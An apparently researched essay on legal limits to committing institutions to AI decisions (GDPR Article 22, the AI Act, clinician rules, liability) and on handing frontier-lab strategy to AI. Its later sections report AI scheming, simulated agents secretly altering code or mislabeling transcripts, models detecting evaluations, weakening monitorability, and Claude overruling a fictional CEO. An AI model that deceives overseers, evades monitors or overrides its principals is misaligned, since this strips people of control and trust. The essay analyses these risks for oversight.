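An ordinary statute can take discretion away from officials, judges and companies, but it can't stop the next legislature from repealing it. Otherwise a party about to lose an election could pass laws that the winners couldn't change. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, for example, generally required two-thirds of MPs to agree before an early election. When the government couldn't get two-thirds in 2019, Parliament passed a short new law by simple majority and the election went ahead.

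A government can still make changing course expensive for itself. In the 1980s, US regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to banks that took over failing savings institutions, and Congress then banned it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but that the government owed damages for breaking its contracts.

The rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors prevents only commitments that no later legislature can end. A legislature could therefore order benefits officials to follow an AI's decisions. The officials would lose case-level override, but the legislature would keep system-level withdrawal because it could repeal the order.

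### Officials who must keep listening

Officials face a stricter limit when a statute gives them discretion. English law, and the law of many countries that follow it, forbids them to "fetter" that discretion by deciding in advance never to depart from a policy.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry could give grants to companies that bought equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could have a policy, even one as precise as a rule, but that an official must not "shut his ears to an application". The company lost because the ministry had considered its arguments before refusing.

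Suppose a benefits agency may waive a debt in cases of hardship, and it announces that it will always follow an AI's decision. A claimant writes that her house burned down last week. If the agency replies only that the AI has decided, it has probably broken the law. It could instead follow the AI by default and have a small team consider any claim that raises something new. Caseworkers would still lose their power to override the AI, and the team could refuse nearly every request, as long as it considered each one properly. The agency might also add the fire to the file and run the AI again, but it is uncertain whether a court would count that as listening to the claimant.

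A legislature can avoid the problem by changing the statute. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions. It also lets the minister override some of those decisions, but only to replace them with ones more favorable to the applicant.

### Company boards

Company directors have a similar duty not to give up their judgment. Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgment, but it allows directors to follow an agreement the company has properly made that restricts their future discretion. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, likewise lets a board delegate tasks but not abandon its responsibility for running the company.

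A retailer's board could therefore sign a two-year contract under which software sets prices and managers may not change them. The board would need good reasons for signing and would have to keep watching the results, because directors also owe the company reasonable care. A board that promised to carry out whatever an AI recommended on any subject would probably no longer be doing its job.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

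Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her about as seriously, such as refusing her a loan. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa*, there are three exceptions:

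- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A bank that relied on either exception could forbid its loan officers to overrule the credit model on their own initiative. But when an applicant asked for human intervention, the bank would need someone with the power to change the result. In 2025, Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser rule that allows most automated decisions if people have similar safeguards.

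The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has made Article 22 hard to avoid. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sold banks scores predicting whether people would repay their debts. The banks formally decided on the loans, but the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (Michalsons, a law firm). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The CJEU left a German court to decide whether national law authorized SCHUFA's scoring.

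After this ruling, a bank can't escape Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the model decides. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that SCHUFA could have stayed outside Article 22 if people had taken part throughout the process, answering questions that shaped the result. That wouldn't help a bank that had promised to follow the score, because the promise would leave its staff with no influence over the outcome.

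European and British regulators have also advised that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as automated. This is a poor test of whether staff actually review the decisions. If an AI is right 99% of the time, careful reviewers will almost always agree with it, and a bank can lower its agreement rate by encouraging bad overrides.

### The AI Act's override and stop button

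Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, law enforcement and biometric identification as high-risk, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers them even when they only advise a person. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, according to the text on the law firm activeMind.legal's website.

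The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act said that people should not interfere with a system if this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" (Laux 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). This exception would have given institutions a legal basis for blocking harmful overrides, but the final text left it out. The Act also requires the organization using the system to give its overseers the necessary authority, so a complete ban on overrides would be difficult to defend. Partial restrictions would be easier to defend, because the Act requires overseers to have override powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". A hospital might, for example, allow only a trained group to override the system.

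None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it without changing its wording. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two new starting dates:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
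| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission may limit how Article 14 applies to some products if other EU safety laws protect people equally well. An institution that binds itself today for five years should plan for these dates.

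### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Some of the clearest limits in the United States come from medicine. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional can decide that care isn't medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer in California therefore can't lawfully bind its reviewers to follow an AI's denials, as UnitedHealth allegedly pressed its staff to do. The prohibition doesn't mention approvals, so insurers have more freedom to automate those.

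Many states also limit corporations' control over how physicians practice medicine, although the rules vary and often exempt hospitals. Where these rules apply, a company that forbade its doctors to overrule diagnostic software could break the law even if the software was more accurate than the doctors. A doctor may still have to answer to her licensing board for following an instruction she knew would harm a patient.

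### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

These laws assume that a person with the power to overrule an algorithm will use that power well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and found little evidence for that assumption. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that most research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt bad tools.

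Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. He argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have kept the score from judges until it improved.

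Green would replace these rules with a two-stage test for government agencies. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and works well. If people are going to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can do so, through experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

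Green wants to keep people involved in most decisions. But he accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone when a decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. His test could justify a binding commitment for these decisions. He would probably object to one for bail in general, because judges have to weigh more than a prediction. Kentucky would answer that its Supreme Court did much of the weighing in advance, when it chose which defendants to release automatically.

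His reading of the research is too pessimistic in places, since the judge in Dane County and the hotline workers in Allegheny County did fairly well. But the case for testing first holds even if overseers usually do well, because a local experiment would show an agency how good its own staff are.

Laux agrees that overseers often fail but thinks better institutions can make them more reliable. He separates people who can affect a decision before it is made from those who can only correct it afterward, such as auditors and appeal panels. Both groups may lack skill or have bad incentives. He proposes designing their jobs on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and let courts review officials. For example, AI auditors could rotate so that none are lenient with a developer in the hope of being rehired.

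Laux expects all six of his principles to improve incentives where they apply, but he is unsure how several would affect skill. Rotation might even reduce it, because auditors would have less time to learn a system. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, but Laux notes that combining only two people's judgments almost never improves accuracy much. His proposals therefore work better against captured or careless overseers than against the problem Green raises, that people struggle to check a system that outperforms them.

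They are also easier to combine with a binding commitment than Laux may intend, since he says he isn't arguing for removing human control. Auditors and appeal panels can correct reversible errors after a decision takes effect, even if staff are not allowed to override the AI before then.

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that requiring human oversight also serves as a management tool. Different laws treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain, and each version lets organizations distribute work and liability differently. This would help explain why lawmakers keep requiring oversight despite weak evidence that it improves accuracy. It also means that an institution that removes the overseer has to decide who will take on the liability.

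### Who answers for the harm?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a human operator sat at the wheel. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* recounts the timing from the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, because its developers hadn't programmed it to recognize jaywalkers. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

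Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, allegedly at her phone. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that had needed nothing from her for 19 minutes, a job people are known to do badly. The company chose the software, the warning time and the staffing, so it had far more control over the risk than she did.

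Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had the power to reject the match and should have used it, but the chief was responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

If nobody could have overridden the AI, an injured patient can't blame an overseer and would have to show that the hospital was careless in adopting or monitoring the software, or that the product was defective. This can make responsibility clearer, because the hospital can't argue that a doctor should have caught the error. The terms of the commitment may also help the patient. If the hospital promised to suspend the AI after five audited errors but kept using it after eight, its own records would be strong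 evidence of carelessness.

Dividing responsibility between the hospital and the vendor is harder. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* draws on British cases about workers who got cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay according to its share of the exposure. But under that rule a victim is not fully compensated if one of the employers is bankrupt, and within months Parliament reversed the ruling for these cancers, letting victims recover the full amount from any responsible employer. Patients harmed by AI would benefit from the same right, especially if the vendor was a small startup.

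The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. It will help people injured by defective software, but not someone wrongly refused a loan by a credit model.

Public bodies are the hardest institutions to hold accountable in court. Judges and legislators in the United States generally can't be sued for damages over the rules they make, so a person harmed by a court's commitment to an algorithm may have nobody to sue. A legislature could pair the commitment with a compensation fund like the US program that pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault.

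## Should AI companies commit to letting advanced AI make strategic decisions?

The companies that build the most advanced AI already use it for much of their own research. They may soon let it make larger decisions, such as when to train a more powerful model and whether that model is safe to release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls this process "handoff". It reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. People still decide whether to take the most consequential steps.

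### Why a track record is hard to build

A court can compare a bail formula with its judges over tens of thousands of cases, but a company that approves four major training runs a year would need 25 years to reach 100 decisions, and it would have replaced the AI long before then. Feedback is also slow or missing. If a company releases a model and nothing goes wrong in the first year, it may have judged the risk well or been lucky. If it holds the model back, it never finds out what would have happened if it had released it.

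Unlike a bail formula, an AI that writes training code, selects training data and grades other models could also shape its successor. Pistillo and colleagues worry about a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI with goals its developers didn't intend builds a more capable successor with the same goals and helps it pass safety tests, and the successor then does the same. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were invented, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in real work.

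Some research decisions, such as which experiment to run, are easier to test because researchers make them all the time and the results often show quickly whether a choice was good. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments so well on eight research tasks that it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts.

AI does much worse when the only standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (Wang 2026, *GPT-6.2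 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not which proposals would have worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A company deciding whether to trust an AI on strategy has the same problem, because when the AI disagrees with the company's experts, the company can't easily tell which of them is wrong.

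### The argument for deferring anyway

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that companies may find deference to AIs hard to avoid. They use "full deference" to mean that AIs do nearly all the work of building safer and more capable successors, deal with outside threats such as a less careful rival, and make the strategic decisions.

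Their main reason is speed. They imagine thousands of copies of an AI, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. In some areas of safety research, people would need many months or even years to check a large project, so a company that insisted on checking everything would fall behind one that didn't. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its work sessions waiting for human input, which means a session without waiting would take about a fifth of the time.

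Greenblatt and Stastny write that deferring to AI in a rush still carries huge risks, and that they would much rather have more time for safety work. But they think a company that has run out of time may have no better option.

Greenblatt and Stastny think deference can go well only if the AIs aren't "scheming", which means pretending to share their developers' goals while secretly working against them. They also think the AIs must do good work on tasks that nobody can easily check, such as deciding when to slow down research. They suggest aiming for AIs whose judgment is comparable to that of the best human experts in AI safety, and whose goals stay stable over the equivalent of decades of work.

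The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if they could make their successors more trustworthy. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of producing a successor that goes permanently wrong. The chance of getting through ten generations safely is then about 60%, and it keeps falling with each new generation. If each generation instead halves the risk for the next, the chance is about 90% after ten generations and barely changes after that. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this self-correcting pattern exists, but they don't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. A company would struggle to tell which pattern it was in, since the first few generations would probably look fine either way.

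They would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. They expect smarter AIs to be more likely to scheme undetected and harder for people to supervise during training. A smarter AI would also work faster, but the extra speed would make little difference if people first need several months to make deference safe. A project needing two years of human work would take about five weeks for an AI that works 20 times as fast and a day and a half for one that works 500 times as fast, so the preparation would be the main delay in either case. The weaker AIs can also investigate whether to trust a stronger one later.

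Greenblatt and Stastny point out that handing decisions over to AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, so a company may put off the handover while it continues to train more powerful models. It could then end up deferring to a more dangerous AI than it needed to.

### Testing whether an AI is ready

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (Clymer, 2025) proposes two conditions for replacing human safety researchers with AI. The AI must be more trustworthy than the people it replaces, and more capable than them in everything the task requires. To test its capability, a company could remove a year of safety research from the AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers the results. Staff would also work with the AI for several months while others tried hard to make it fail.

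Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify. One proposal is to have AIs do the equivalent of several years of supervised research on whether to defer, and log everything they do. People would then sample the log. For example, a researcher who thought of an objection could check whether the AIs had considered it and, if so, read that part. Testers would first plant errors and sabotage to see how many these checks caught.

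In the replies, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Suppose a foundation wrongly believes that advanced AI is decades away, and holds an essay contest to find its mistakes. If the judges always pick the most reassuring essay, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to write reassuring essays.

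Clymer's answer was to go in small steps. An AI that can faithfully imitate three months of an expert's work could build and check one that imitates six months, which could then build one that imitates a year. Clymer later described this as an illustration, and expected companies to rely mainly on training tasks whose answers can be checked. Another commenter objected that this relies on the hope that good performance on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. The gap between *TasteVal* and *TASTE* gives that objection some support, since current models are excellent at choosing experiments but poor at predicting which proposals experts prefer.

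Another objection is that if a test catches an AI planning to deceive people, training the AI until the warning signs disappear might only teach it to hide them. One commenter suggested using the test only to reject models, never to train them. Suppose that 100 of 200 candidate models are schemers, and that the test flags 80% of the schemers and 10% of the others. Then 20 schemers and 90 honest models pass, so about 18% of the models that pass are schemers. If developers instead trained all 200 until they all passed, as many as half might still be schemers.

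Filtering is better, but an 18% risk is still far too high for handing over a company's strategy. A real company also wouldn't know how many schemers its test catches. It can try the test on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave, but Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish such models from the ones in ordinary use.

### Models that suspect a test

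An advanced AI may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, whereas a bail formula gives the same score either way. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

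A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. To learn whether suspicion affects behavior, testers have to compare cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, 1,000 cases would include only about 40 where it doesn't, and those might be unusual in other ways. A good result could therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching.

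If a model could never rule out a test, it might always behave well for that reason. This would offer little reassurance once a company fully deferred to an AI, because an AI that ran much of the company's research for months would have good reason to think the situation was real. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that such a large change may be obvious to the AI. Their testing plan assumes that the company has already ruled out scheming by other means, although they think ruling it out is most of the difficulty in becoming confident that deference is safe.

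Catching misbehavior after a handoff is becoming harder too. Companies often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. People can check only a tiny part of the work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts on the platform.

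### Would anyone give up the power to take back control?

Neither essay argues for giving up the power to override AI decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs that accept modification and shutdown through an official process, keep checking whether deference is going well, and bring people back in if that seems better. People would still decide long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt and Stastny also consider leaving the highest strategic decisions to people, though they doubt that this would make deference much less demanding. Clymer doesn't propose that companies promise never to intervene.

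But a company can keep the right to take back control and still lose the ability to do it. By Greenblatt and Stastny's definition, a company that fully defers to AI no longer has control, because it would be in trouble if the AI were seriously misaligned. The shutdown process would then work only if the AI respected it, much as the switch in the off-switch game helps only if the AI doesn't disable it. Clymer imagines a researcher who has become a rubber stamp because they must approve 10,000 four-hour tasks every 24 hours, as much work as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day.

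Greenblatt and Stastny come closest to arguing for a binding commitment when they say that a company's leaders might reject a careful AI's advice to slow down because they want to stay ahead. A company could guard against this by promising to pause whenever the AI recommends it, while remaining free to pause when it doesn't. The promise would bind people in only one direction, like Kentucky's bail formula. It shouldn't cover decisions to retrain, replace or shut down the AI itself, because a misaligned AI might recommend a pause to prevent people from replacing it. A company with a close rival might refuse to make such a promise unless the rival did too.

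### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues want a commitment in the opposite direction. They ask companies to disclose which decisions they will keep in human hands however capable AI becomes. They don't propose a fixed list, but their examples include:

- approving a large training run
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- shutting down agents or training runs

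Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

A published list of the decisions a company will not hand over to AI could work as a commitment device. Each decision it hands over makes the company faster, and the temptation grows if it expects its rivals to do the same. Handing over more decisions quietly would be harder if the company had already told a government which ones it would keep.

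If shutdowns are on the list, they may need an exception for emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company could let an automated monitor stop an agent immediately and require a person's approval to restart it.

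Reserving a decision for people doesn't ensure that they really make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever has the information. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which each AI agent was secretly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices, since some people would have chosen the same option anyway. If there were two equally attractive options, about half would have done so by chance. Still, an executive who sees only the options and arguments that an AI has prepared may have much less control than she thinks.

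Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for approval and counting how many of the flawed ones people override. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. The method suits strategic decisions because real ones are too rare to provide a track record, but a company can create as many test cases as its executives have time to read.

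An executive who rejected every proposal would catch every planted flaw, so the company should also count how many sound proposals she rejects. Flaws that people invent may be easier to spot than flaws that a capable AI has tried to conceal, so the company should have an AI write some of the planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably inflates their scores. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work after automated monitors flag it.

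If a company's executives approve most of the flawed proposals in a test, the company should give them more time and independent evidence, such as an analysis by a different developer's model, or postpone the decision. Their low score wouldn't justify removing people from the decision, because the company has no good estimate of how well the AI would do without them.

### What the developers say

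Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people should stay in control. Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody can revoke a much larger step and wants to avoid it for now.

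A model may not behave as its developer intends. In a simulation reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if Claude's motives were ethical, because later AIs might act on selfish ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight (OpenAI 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The document covers model behavior, so it doesn't settle which decisions OpenAI's managers should keep for themselves.

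On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI 2026, *Research acceleration*). The two goals are compatible if people can still understand and stop what the automated researcher does, even if they no longer check each experiment. But OpenAI has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues).

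These positions don't support a binding commitment to follow AI on strategy, but they are also weak commitments to keep people in charge. Each company can rewrite its own documents, and one that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. The agreement that Altman and Brockman propose could be firmer, but only if outsiders could verify that companies were complying. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the most extensive independent assessment to date, by the evaluator METR at Anthropic, fell short of such verification. Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence from the published report, and a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped.
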